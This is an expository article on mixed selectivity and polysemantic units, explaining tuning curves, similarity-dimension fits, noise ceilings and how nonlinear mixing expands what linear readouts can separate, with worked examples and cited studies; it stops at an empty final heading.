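# Mixed selectivity and polysemantic units as obstacles to low-dimensional tuning descriptions

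## Tuning curves, similarity dimensions and units that mix variables

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on more than one variable of a stimulus or task. Polysemanticity is a related property in artificial neural networks, where a polysemantic unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Both properties complicate the practice of describing a unit (a recorded neuron, or an artificial neuron or channel) by plotting its response over one or a few variables. Neuroscientists have long used such plots, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have adopted them more recently. The plots are easy to read, but when a unit mixes variables, they can leave out much of what it contributes to the population around it.

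### Tuning curves

The simplest plot of this kind is the tuning curve, f(θ) = E[r | θ], which gives a unit's average response r as a function of a variable θ. In the classic case, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the firing rate of many neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex depends on the position and orientation of an edge. The tuning curve for orientation is bell-shaped, with a peak at the neuron's preferred angle.

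An observer learns nothing about θ from a flat tuning curve. A bell-shaped curve also leaves some ambiguity, because edges tilted equally far to either side of the preferred angle produce the same response, and only units with other preferences can separate them. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) consider tuning curves a useful first-order description of what single neurons encode. They warn against treating the curve as the mechanism, because a neuron's activity also depends on its spatial and temporal context and on the state of its network.

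### Building a similarity space

Experimenters can order edges by angle, but they have no such scale in advance for pictures of hammers, dogs and armchairs, so they derive one from similarity. They obtain a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli. An algorithm such as multidimensional scaling then places each stimulus in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, so that the distances between points match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. The axes of that space are similarity dimensions.

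The dissimilarities can come from people's judgments. Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, used similarity ratings from ten people for every pair of 120 images in each of several domains. They started from the 4,096 numbers that VGG-19, an image-recognition network, uses to represent a picture, and trained a narrow extra layer so that the inner product of two compressed pictures predicted their rated similarity. For animals, six dimensions accounted for about 60% of the variance in the ratings, and 64 dimensions for only slightly more. The first axis ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from the rest. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, took 66 dimensions for 1,854 kinds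 of object from a model of millions of odd-one-out choices, in which people pick the object that fits least well with the others.

Researchers can instead compute the dissimilarities from recordings. Each stimulus evokes a pattern of responses across many units, and the distance between two patterns measures how differently the population responds to the two stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the table of all these distances a representational dissimilarity matrix.

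Distances alone do not determine the axes, because rotating the whole arrangement leaves every distance unchanged. A researcher therefore needs another rule for choosing directions before calling one of them "animacy". Jha and colleagues chose the directions along which their compressed images spread out most.

Once every stimulus has coordinates, a unit's tuning can be described by its response at each point. The responses usually form either a ramp or a bump, and *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both in neurosurgical patients who looked at 500 photographs of objects. In the ventral temporal cortex, a visual region on the underside of the brain, activity at many electrodes changed steadily along an axis, for instance from natural to artificial objects. Cao and colleagues call this ramp axis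 coding. Single neurons deeper in the temporal lobe responded to objects within one region of the space, which is a bump, or region coding.

A similarity space can be reduced to a single axis. In *Neural and behavioral similarity-driven tuning curves for manipulable objects*, Valério, Peres and colleagues (2025) computed the similarity of 80 everyday objects from features that 130 people had listed for them. They then showed volunteers in a brain scanner a series of pictures of one object, which weakens the brain's response, followed by a different object, which revives it. When the first object was scissors, for example, a knife was very close, a grater close, a sponge distant and a match very distant. In several visual areas, the response recovered more when the new object was less similar to the first. These tuning curves plot the response against similarity to a reference object, so two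 objects can share a position on the axis while differing from the reference in entirely different ways.

### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

A unit has pure selectivity if its response depends on only one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a sum of separate effects of several variables, and nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to a combination differs from that sum. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, credit the term "mixed selectivity" to Rigotti, Barak and colleagues' *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), a study of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports flexible behaviour.

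Four imaginary units illustrate the definitions. Suppose an experiment has two variables, A and B, each either absent or present, so that there are four conditions, or combinations of values. For example, A might be a cue and B the context in which the animal sees it.

| Unit | Neither | B alone | A alone | Both | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | pure |
| Adding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | linear mixed |
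| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | nonlinear mixed |
| Match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | nonlinear mixed |

Mixing is linear if A has the same effect whether or not B is present, and nonlinear otherwise. A raises the adding unit's response by 1 in both cases. It raises the conjunction unit's response by 1 only when B is present. It lowers the match unit's response by 1 when B is absent and raises it by 1 when B is present.

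Tuning curves over one variable do not show the match unit's selectivity at all. Averaged over B, its response is 0.5 with or without A, and the curve for B is just as flat. A researcher who plotted only these two curves would discard the unit as untuned.

For real recordings, *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) recommends regression. The researcher predicts a unit's firing rate from the chosen variables. One reliable coefficient indicates pure selectivity, and several indicate linear mixing. The researcher then adds products such as A × B to the model. If the larger model predicts held-out data significantly better, the unit mixes nonlinearly. The form of the model therefore limits which kinds of mixing a researcher can find. Contier and colleagues predicted the signal of each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue containing many neurons, as a weighted sum of their 66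 dimensions. They found a few strong weights in areas selective for faces or scenes and broader, "mixed" weights in much of the remaining visual cortex. A weighted sum has no terms for combinations of dimensions, so it can reveal only linear mixing.

Nonlinear mixing requires no special mechanism. Tye and colleagues model a neuron as summing its inputs and passing the total through a nonlinearity, which can be an ordinary firing threshold. If neither input alone can reach the threshold but both together can, the neuron is a conjunction unit. A neuron that receives different signals will therefore mix them almost by default.

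Tye and colleagues' definition of mixed selectivity requires the variables to be statistically independent. If a mouse always runs fastest in the same stretch of corridor, a neuron that responds only to place will also appear to respond to speed. *INTENSE* (2026) presents a method for finding the behavioural variables that a neuron's calcium signal reflects. In recordings from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, correlations between behavioural variables accounted for about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity. The method can miss couplings that unfold over seconds, so some of the remaining mixed selectivity may also be spurious.

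Whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, describe a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to those two variables, but may count as pure if they are replaced by a single variable, the value of the action. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron may also look pure only because nobody has varied the other things it responds to. A finding that a neuron is pure rests on seeing no effect from the few other variables tested, so it is weaker than it sounds.

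### Polysemantic units

Interpretability researchers usually find units that mix variables by running a large collection of inputs through a network and looking at the ones that excite each unit most, rather than by testing a grid of conditions. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues used this method in 2024 on ResNet50, an image classifier. They found one unit that responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responded to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Such units are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

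*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines polysemanticity as responses to several unrelated properties and mixed selectivity as responses to combinations of task variables. The lipstick unit can be called polysemantic without testing its response to lipstick and a boar together, which could be the sum of the two separate responses or something else. To classify the unit as linear or nonlinear mixed, an experimenter would have to treat lipstick and boar as variables and test all four conditions.

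Polysemanticity depends on the observer as well. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning for an observer who thinks in terms of mammals and two for an observer who thinks in terms of species. Polysemanticity is more loosely defined than mixed selectivity, because a neuroscientist states the variables before the analysis, whereas someone judges whether images are "unrelated" on seeing them.

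### The population and its readout

Other neurons or later layers receive a unit's activity together with that of many other units. To study what information this combined activity carries, researchers use activity space, which has one axis per unit and one point per condition. A point's coordinates are the responses of all the units in that condition. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe a unit's tuning curve as the projection of these points onto that unit's axis. They also show that very different sets of tuning curves can give the same distances between conditions, because rotating the points changes every unit's curve but preserves those distances.

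For the A-only unit, the adding unit and a unit that responds only to B, the four points of the 2×2 design lie on a plane, because the adding unit's response is the sum of the other two. If the match unit replaces the B-only unit, the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron instead.

The covariance eigenvalues show the same difference. The covariance matrix measures how much the responses of each pair of units vary together across conditions. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular principal directions of the cloud of points, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25 and 0 with the B-only unit, and about 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10 with the match unit. The total variance is 1 in both cases, but only the population with the match unit has variance along a third direction.

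Narrow tuning can also add directions, even when units do not mix variables. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider a population tuned to orientation alone. Nearly all the variance falls along two principal directions when the bell-shaped tuning curves are wide, but it spreads over many when they are narrow. *Ramp-shaped neural tuning supports graded population-level representation of the object-to-scene continuum* reports a similar result from simulations of idealised tuning along a continuum from single objects to whole scenes, where ramps produce a one-dimensional space and narrow bell-shaped curves a much higher-dimensional one. The number of variables in a description therefore does not by itself show how many directions the population occupies.

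Those directions matter because a linear readout can use them. A linear readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, it divides activity space with a flat plane and responds to the points on one side. Tye and colleagues use it as a minimal model of a downstream neuron.

No choice of weights lets a readout of the A-only, B-only and adding units respond only when A and B match, that is, when both are present or both are absent. Each unit's responses to "neither" and "both" have the same total as its responses to "A alone" and "B alone", so the readout's weighted sums do too. To detect a match, the sums for "neither" and "both" would have to be above the threshold and the other two below it, which would make the totals unequal.

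Adding one conjunction unit removes the obstacle. With a weight of −1 on the adding unit and +2 on the conjunction unit, the four weighted sums are 0, −1, −1 and 0, and a threshold of −0.5 separates match from mismatch. The conjunction unit's own tuning curves show only mild preferences for A and for B. The best description that adds those two preferences accounts for two-thirds of the unit's variance, which many researchers would accept as a decent fit. But the readout depends on the remaining third, which is positive in the two matching conditions and negative in the other two.

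## Fitting a unit's responses over a few similarity dimensions

To describe a unit over similarity dimensions, a researcher fits a function that predicts the unit's response from a stimulus's coordinates on those dimensions. The researcher has to choose the dimensions and the form of the function, test the fit on held-out data, and compare the score with the highest score possible given trial-to-trial noise. A low score does not by itself show that the unit lacks a low-dimensional description, because a poor choice of dimensions or function also lowers the score.

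### Choosing the dimensions and the function

Some researchers take their dimensions from outside the recordings. Contier and colleagues used the 66 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), Shi, Bi and colleagues ran pictures of faces and other objects through AlexNet, an image-classification network, and kept the 60 directions along which the activity of a late layer varied most.

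Others derive the dimensions from the responses themselves. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, factorised a table of brain responses with one row per image and one column per voxel. Each resulting dimension has a non-negative value for every image and a non-negative weight for every voxel. To choose the number of dimensions, they hid one block of the table, estimated the factors from the other blocks, and checked how well those factors predicted the hidden block. The prediction is worse when there are too few dimensions to capture the real structure or so many that they fit noise.

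Four forms of function are common. The table lists how many parameters each one has in a space of five dimensions, with six levels per dimension for the forms that need levels.

| Form | Predicted response | Values to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp along an axis | a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates | 6 |
| Single bump | a baseline plus a round peak at one point | 8 |
| Sum of curves | one free curve per dimension, added together | 26 |
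| Joint surface | a separate value for every combination of levels | 7,776 |

A ramp is a sum of straight lines, one for each dimension. A bump can't be written as a sum of separate curves for each dimension, because the effect of a step along one dimension depends on the position along the others. The step changes the response a lot if that position is near the peak and very little if it is far away.

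Only the joint surface can represent every possible interaction between the dimensions, but few experiments could collect enough data to fit it. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, showed monkeys each stimulus eight times, for 200 milliseconds with 200-millisecond gaps. With the same timing and repeats, showing one stimulus for each of the 7,776 grid cells would take almost seven hours of uninterrupted viewing. Photographs also do not spread evenly over a grid, so many grid cells would stay empty however long the recording lasted.

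### Held-out data and the noise ceiling

Adding free parameters can only improve a function's fit to the data used to estimate them, because they let it follow the noise. Cross-validation guards against this by fitting the function to part of the data and scoring it on the rest, usually with R², the share of the variance in the held-out responses that the predictions account for. A function that predicts no better than the mean scores zero, and an overfitted one can score below zero. Contier and colleagues left out one of their 12 scanning sessions at a time, which also keeps the quirks of a single session from inflating the score.

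Even a perfect description explains less than 100% of the variance in a neuron's responses, because responses to the same picture vary from trial to trial. A description can account only for the explainable variance, which *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* defines as the portion due to stimulus identity rather than to variation between trials. If S is the variance across stimuli, N the variance across repeats of one stimulus, and n the number of repeats averaged, the noise ceiling is S / (S + N/n).

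Suppose a unit averages 0, 0, 0 and 12 spikes for four stimuli, so the variance across stimuli, S, is 27, and suppose the noise variance, N, is also 27. On single trials, the ceiling on explained variance is 50%, so a function that captures two-thirds of the variance across stimuli scores 33%, which looks poor. Averaging over eight repeats raises the ceiling to 89%, and the same function scores 59%. Dividing the score by the ceiling gives 67% in both cases.

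Contier and colleagues divided each voxel's R² by its ceiling in this way. The correction makes brain regions easier to compare, but it is unreliable where the ceiling is low. At a ceiling of 5%, the cut-off they used for some of their summaries, a raw R² of 1% becomes 20%.

### What a sum of curves misses

In the 2×2 example, the conjunction unit's response is 12 when A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, so its mean response is 3. The presence of A raises the average from 0 to 6, and so does the presence of B. The best sum of two curves therefore predicts −3 for neither, 3 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 9 for both. This sum accounts for two-thirds of the variance, even though every prediction is wrong by 3 and one is a negative spike count. For the match unit, both curves are flat, so the best sum explains none of the variance.

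The additive share shrinks quickly as a conjunction grows. Take a unit that fires only when k binary variables are all present, and code each variable as +1 for present and −1 for absent. The response is then proportional to the product of k factors of the form (1 + s), where s is the code for one variable. Multiplied out, the product has 2^k terms of equal size, one for each subset of the variables. If all combinations are equally common, the terms are uncorrelated, and every term except the constant contributes the same variance. Only k of them involve a single variable, so

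additive share = k / (2^k − 1).

This gives 67% for two variables, 43% for three, 27% for four and 16% for five. Adding the product of every pair of variables to the model, a common next step, raises the share to 86% for three variables but only 48% for five.

These figures also depend on how often each variable is present. If A and B occur independently, each with probability p, the additive share for the two-variable conjunction is 2p/(1 + p), which is 18% when p is 0.1 and 95% when p is 0.9. The match unit's curves are flat only in a balanced design. If B is present in 80% of the stimuli, the unit's average response is 0.2 without A and 0.8 with A. Two laboratories could therefore record the same neuron with different pictures and disagree about how strongly it mixes the variables.

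Two dimensions are still enough to describe both units, because a joint surface over A and B needs only four values and fits each unit exactly. The conjunction unit can also be fit exactly by multiplying the two curves instead of adding them, with the curve for A going from 0 to 1 and the curve for B from 0 to 12. A product of curves cannot describe the match unit. To produce responses to "neither" and "both", each curve would have to be above zero whether its variable was absent or present, and the product would then also give a response to A alone.

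Yet the match unit can be described exactly along a single axis, which runs diagonally between the axes for A and B. Position on this axis is the number of the two variables present, and the unit's responses at 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 1. Similarities between stimuli don't determine the rotation of the axes, so a sum of curves may fail only because the researcher chose an unhelpful rotation. The fit of a ramp doesn't depend on the rotation, because a ramp can point in any direction.

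### Three causes of a poor fit

A model can fit poorly because it treats interacting effects as additive, because it omits a dimension, or because the unit's preferred stimuli lie in separate regions of the space. The variance explained does not show which of these is the cause. Consider a unit that gives 12 spikes when A, B and C are all present and none otherwise. A sum of curves over all three variables explains 43% of the variance. A joint surface over A and B, which omits C, also explains 43%. It predicts 6 spikes whenever A and B are both present, because C is present in half of those cases.

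Adding product terms brings the sum of curves up to 100%, but no function of A and B can improve on the joint surface. That surface's errors all fall on stimuli that contain both A and B. Half of these stimuli evoke 12 spikes and half evoke none. Each stimulus evokes the same response on every repeat, so the errors are not noise. Researchers have to estimate noise from repeats of one stimulus. If they used different stimuli with the same coordinates, they would count the effect of C as noise and the fit would look complete.

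A function with a single peak misses some of a unit's preferred stimuli when they lie in separate regions. If a unit's responses at five evenly spaced points along an axis are 12, 0, 0, 0 and 12, a straight line explains none of the variance, and the best curve with one peak explains 38%. In two dimensions, adding together one curve per dimension can predict peaks where the unit doesn't respond. If the unit responds equally at two opposite corners of a square and not at the other two, the best-fitting sum predicts the same response at all four.

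| Cause | Joint surface over the same dimensions | Different stimuli with the same coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Effects interact | reaches the ceiling | evoke the same response |
| A dimension is missing | stays below the ceiling | evoke reliably different responses |
| Preferred stimuli lie apart | reaches the ceiling, with several peaks | evoke the same response |

When there are too many dimensions to fit a joint surface, a researcher can still include products of pairs of dimensions in the model, fit several bumps, or look for stimuli that are close together in the space but evoke reliably different responses.

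Separate regions can also be a sign of a missing dimension. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, show a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex that responded strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. To find out what such neurons respond to, they used a search algorithm that repeatedly altered pictures to raise the firing rate at one recording site. They ran the search in parallel with two image generators, one that produces textures and one that produces whole objects. At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition, the texture search arrived at a brown curved surface and the object search at a bird on grass. Both images drove the site about equally, and the bird's neck had a similar curved edge.

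Wang and Ponce then mapped which parts of the images best predicted each site's responses. The maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 within the same site and 0.004 across different sites. The final images were also more alike within a site, with a mean similarity of 0.414 against 0.397 across sites. Wang and Ponce conclude that the neurons respond to local features that recur in different objects, rather than to unrelated things. If so, a dimension for curved edges would group the bird with the brown surface. But the difference in image similarity is small compared with the spread of about 0.08 between pairs, so some sites may well respond to things that have nothing in common.

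### Ramps in face space

The best-known success of this kind of fit used a ramp. In *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, Chang and Tsao (2017) recorded cells in macaque face patches, regions of the inferotemporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. They described faces as points in a 50-dimensional space. Half of the dimensions captured appearance, according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*. Each cell's firing rate was proportional to a face's position along a single axis in this space.

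Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* gives the example of a cell whose axis combines nose width and eye size. The cell would not respond to a change in lip shape. It has linear mixed selectivity for both features, but its tuning is one-dimensional because its response depends on a single weighted sum of the two and does not change along the 49 directions orthogonal to that axis.

In their commentary on the study, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) dispute that it cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They write that researchers had long proposed that a population of cells encodes a face, and that the rival idea of one cell per face was a straw man. Their point affects how much the ramp explains about recognition but not the quality of the fit.

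Shi and colleagues tested whether a face cell has one axis in a general space of objects, in which case fitting a ramp to faces or to other objects should recover the same axis. They showed monkeys 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects and fitted a ramp to each set separately. In the main analysis they kept the 151 cells for which both ramps predicted held-out images. The two axes were unrelated, with weights that correlated at 0.16 on the first dimension and −0.07 on the second. Neither ramp explained any of the variance in responses to the other set. In one cell the ramps scored 0.62 for objects and 0.54 for faces but pointed in opposite directions. As a control, Shi and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet units, which have a single axis by construction, and found that the face and object axes did correlate.

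When Shi and colleagues refitted the ramps in 20-millisecond windows, the face and object axes agreed from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and then the face axis reversed. In the patch they studied most closely, 62% of cells clearly reversed their tuning to faces along the first two dimensions. A ramp fitted to the average response blends the two phases, and would be flat if their slopes were equal and opposite. Describing the reversal requires a time dimension, which similarity spaces for still pictures lack.

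A ramp may also be one side of a bump. Wang and Ponce (2022) proposed in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* that classic tuning curves are slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. In later experiments, they started from the image at which a search had ended and moved away from it in 10 to 20 directions. When the search had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the reliably tuned curves were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. When it had not, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. Near a peak, most slices pass over the top, while further away many just climb the slope. A good ramp fit therefore describes a unit only over the range of stimuli tested, and the response may level off or fall beyond it.

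### Neurons tested with varied images

Faces are a favourable case because they resemble one another. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure of Visual Object Representations*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) recorded 94 inferotemporal neurons while monkeys saw 213 pictures of varied objects. The first two principal components of the population's responses explained only about 15% of the variance. Principal components are chosen to explain the most variance, so ramps over any other two dimensions shared by all the neurons would have done no better on these data. Part of the remaining 85% is trial noise.

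Giving each neuron its own two dimensions helps somewhat. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques and 394 in V4, an area midway through the visual system. For each neuron they trained a "digital twin", a deep network that predicts its response to any image. They then searched more than a million photographs for those the twin predicted would excite the neuron most and least. Many neurons fired steadily even at a blank screen, so some pictures could push their activity below that baseline. A neuron's least exciting pictures resembled one another about as much as its most exciting ones did. These neurons have a preferred feature and also a distinct non-preferred feature, which a search for preferred stimuli alone would miss.

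Karantzas and colleagues described each of about 200,000 images by its similarity to a neuron's most exciting image and its similarity to the least exciting one. They measured similarity with DreamSim, a model tuned to human judgements. In V4, a ramp over these two similarities explained on average 23% of the variance for neurons with graded responses, and 13% for neurons that responded strongly to only a few images. The choice of reference images mattered, since random ones lowered these figures to 4% and 2%.

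Karantzas and colleagues infer from this that a low-dimensional subspace approximates V4 responses well, but the scores support a weaker conclusion. The scores were computed on the twins' predictions, which contain no trial noise, so the highest possible score is 100%. The remaining 77% is structure in the twins' responses that a ramp over two similarities does not capture. The twins are also imperfect, and only 205 of the 394 V4 neurons had a twin accurate enough to use.

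The similarity ramps explained less in the primary visual cortex than in V4, even though the twins predicted neurons there better. Karantzas and colleagues suggest that DreamSim's space does not capture the simple features these neurons respond to. Wang and Ponce also found that results depended on the choice of space. In the primary visual cortex, all 10 searches with the texture generator raised the firing rate, but none of the 10 with the object generator did. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators performed almost equally, with 67 and 65 successes out of 106.

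Zhivago and Arun found a regularity that could simplify such fits. They recorded 99 inferotemporal neurons with 116 stimuli based on eight silhouettes, including a camel and a jug. The stimuli included gradual morphs between two silhouettes and versions of one silhouette that differed in size, position or orientation. Neurons sharply tuned along one series of morphs tended to be sharply tuned along another, with a correlation of 0.70 between two of the series. Neurons that responded to few of the eight shapes also tended to be selective for size (0.76). In a separate test of 28 neurons, selectivity for shapes correlated with selectivity for textures (0.68).

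Each neuron seems to be tuned either sharply along every dimension or broadly along every dimension, which Zhivago and Arun interpret as a constraint that reduces the dimensionality of tuning. This constraint would justify fitting a bump with one width instead of a separate width for each dimension. It simplifies the fit only modestly, because it does not limit which features a neuron prefers or how many peaks its tuning has. The fit could also miss part of the tuning. In the same data, a sharply tuned neuron responds differently when a shape changes size or position, but a space built from the similarity of objects may have no dimension for either.

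### Voxels

Brain scans allow much larger sets of pictures. Contier and colleagues analysed three people's responses to 8,740 images and compared similarity dimensions with plain categories such as "animal" and "vehicle". They put the dimensions at a disadvantage by using only 30 of them against 52 categories. In higher visual areas, the dimensions uniquely explained a median of 10% of the explainable variance, against 2% for the categories, while the two models shared 19%. Continuous dimensions therefore carry information that category labels leave out. But the two models together left much of the explainable variance in a typical voxel unexplained.

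van Dyck and colleagues looked inside areas that are known for preferring one category. They analysed four people's responses to thousands of natural scenes and kept only the dimensions that recurred in all four. They found eight in an area selective for faces, 20 in one for bodies and 10 in one for scenes, which explained 33%, 39% and 29% of the variance. The face area's dimensions included animals, food and text. Voxels with a stronger preference for their area's category did not have noticeably fewer dimensions. This does not contradict the few strong weights that Contier and colleagues found in such areas, because they compared whole areas with the rest of the visual cortex, not the voxels within one area.

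Neither study shows that single neurons mix these dimensions. A voxel pools the activity of many neurons, and van Dyck and colleagues note that more discrete tuning may exist at finer scales. If half the neurons in a voxel responded only to A and the other half only to B, the voxel would show linear mixed selectivity even though no neuron in it mixed the two. Pooling can also hide mixing. If half the neurons responded when A and B were both present or both absent, and the other half responded when exactly one was present, the voxel's total response would be the same in all four conditions, even though every neuron mixed the two variables nonlinearly.

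## Counting the readouts that a code permits

The share of variance that a tuning description explains does not show how other neurons could use the rest. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, address this by asking how many different rules a linear readout could apply to a population's activity. They point out that a population can carry information that a linear readout cannot extract. The retina carries all the information an animal needs to recognise what it sees, but extracting it takes circuits as complex as the visual system. Similarly, highly specialised neurons could carry every variable in a task, but a linear readout could not respond to most combinations of those variables.

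### Eight conditions on a cube

Three variables, A, B and C, each present or absent, give eight conditions. If a population carries all three variables and every unit has pure or linear mixed selectivity, the eight points in activity space form the corners of a cube, possibly stretched or slanted. Stretching and slanting do not change which groups of corners a plane can separate. Adding more units of the same kind does not change this either, because the points still span only three dimensions.

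A rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight conditions, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible labellings. A linear readout of the cube can produce 104 of them. Many of these are lopsided, such as "yes only if all three are present", so researchers often count only balanced dichotomies, which put four conditions in each group. The 35 balanced dichotomies fall into six kinds. The table shows how many of each kind a linear readout can separate, first on the cube and then as the population gains units that mix variables nonlinearly. Each column includes the units added in earlier columns.

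| Kind of rule | Example | Total | Cube | + A×B | + A×C | + B×C | + A×B×C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable | report A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | at least two are present | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Context-dependent | if A, report B, otherwise C | 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Exception | report A, but reverse the answer if B and C are both present | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
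| Match | A and B are both present or both absent | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity | an odd number are present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All balanced dichotomies | | 35 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 34 | 35 |
| All labellings | | 256 | 104 | 146 | 196 | 254 | 256 |

The context-dependent rules matter most for the argument because animals and people often have to respond to the same thing differently in different situations. There are 12 of them (3 × 2 × 2) because any of the three variables can be the context, either of the other two can be the one reported when the context variable is present, and the readout can report both the same way round or reverse one.

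None of the 12 is possible on the cube. The rule "if A, report B, otherwise C" requires a yes when only A and B are present or only C is present, and a no when only A and C are present or only B is present. Each pair of conditions contains A, B and C exactly once, so the readout's weighted sums add up to the same total for both pairs. No threshold can therefore separate the pairs, just as with the match rule for two variables.

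One conjunction unit for A and B is enough to make this rule possible. For example, a readout can use weights of +1 for a C-only unit, −1 for an A-only unit and +2 for the conjunction unit, with a threshold of 0.5. When A is present, the sum passes the threshold only if B is present, and when A is absent, only if C is present. The same unit allows eight of the 12 context-dependent rules, those in which A or B is the context. A unit that mixes A with C allows the other four.

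Once the population includes all three pairwise products, parity is the only classification that a linear readout still cannot make. Each variable and each pairwise product has the same total over the four odd conditions as over the four even ones, so no weighted sum of them can separate the two groups. Reading out parity requires a unit whose response depends on all three variables jointly.

### Cover's theorem and random mixing

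Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the number of separable labellings for points in general position, which in three dimensions means that no four points lie on one plane. For P points that occupy D directions, the number is

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, D)],

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

The proof adds one point at a time. Each labelling of the old points that a plane can produce extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some plane that produces it can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the plane through a fixed point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend both ways is the count for the old points in D − 1 directions. Starting from a single point and adding these contributions at each step gives the formula.

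For eight points in three directions, the theorem gives 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, half of the 256 possible labellings. The cube permits only 104 because four of its corners lie on each face, so they are not in general position. For four, five, six and seven directions, the theorem gives 198, 240, 254 and 256. The number of directions therefore limits how many labellings a linear readout can produce, and the arrangement of the points determines how close the code comes to that limit.

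The gap widens quickly in larger designs. With n variables of k values each, units without nonlinear mixing can occupy at most n(k − 1) directions, while the conditions could fill k^n − 1. Three variables with four values each make 64 conditions. Without nonlinear mixing, their points occupy at most nine directions, and linear readouts can produce at most about one in 330 million of the possible labellings. With nonlinear mixing, the points can occupy all 63 directions, which makes every labelling separable.

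A population does not need a purpose-built unit for each product. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2022) explain in *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* that random connections can be enough, because a firing threshold makes a unit mix its inputs. In the cube example, a unit with random weights and a firing threshold responds to the corners on one side of a random plane. Suppose that plane makes it a majority unit, with output m. If present is coded as +1 and absent as −1, and m is coded the same way, then m = (a + b + c − abc)/2. A quarter of its variance comes from the three-way product. A readout can recover that product as abc = a + b + c − 2m, so three pure units and one majority unit are enough for parity.

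Fusi and colleagues stress that the units must also differ from one another. A thousand copies of one conjunction unit add only one direction to the cube. Seven different threshold units can fill all seven directions, but only if no unit's responses are a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Random wiring does not guarantee this. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020), Johnston, Palmer and Freedman note that random networks need many more neurons than the minimum to represent every high-order combination, although plausible learning rules could reduce the excess.

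### Two meanings of shattering dimensionality

Researchers use "shattering dimensionality" both for the number of dichotomies that a linear readout can separate and for the readout's mean accuracy over all dichotomies. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduce it as a count in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, but formally define it as the mean accuracy over balanced dichotomies. Their monkeys performed a task with eight trial types, which have the same 35 balanced dichotomies as the cube. Three of these corresponded to context, reward value and correct action.

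On a noiseless cube, a linear readout can separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies, or 20%, but its mean accuracy across all 35 is 89% with the best possible weights. The accuracy is much higher because a readout that fails to separate a dichotomy can still classify most conditions correctly. It gets seven of the eight conditions right for each context-dependent or exception rule, and six for each match rule and for parity.

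The figure also depends on how the readout is trained. Least-squares training gives every unit zero weight for a match rule, so the readout performs at chance there, and the mean over all 35 falls to 77%. Even a code that carries only A, with the eight conditions collapsed onto two points, averages 63% with the best weights. A population with no nonlinear mixing can therefore reach a mean accuracy in the high eighties, and chance level is a poor baseline for judging that mean.

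### Signal and noise

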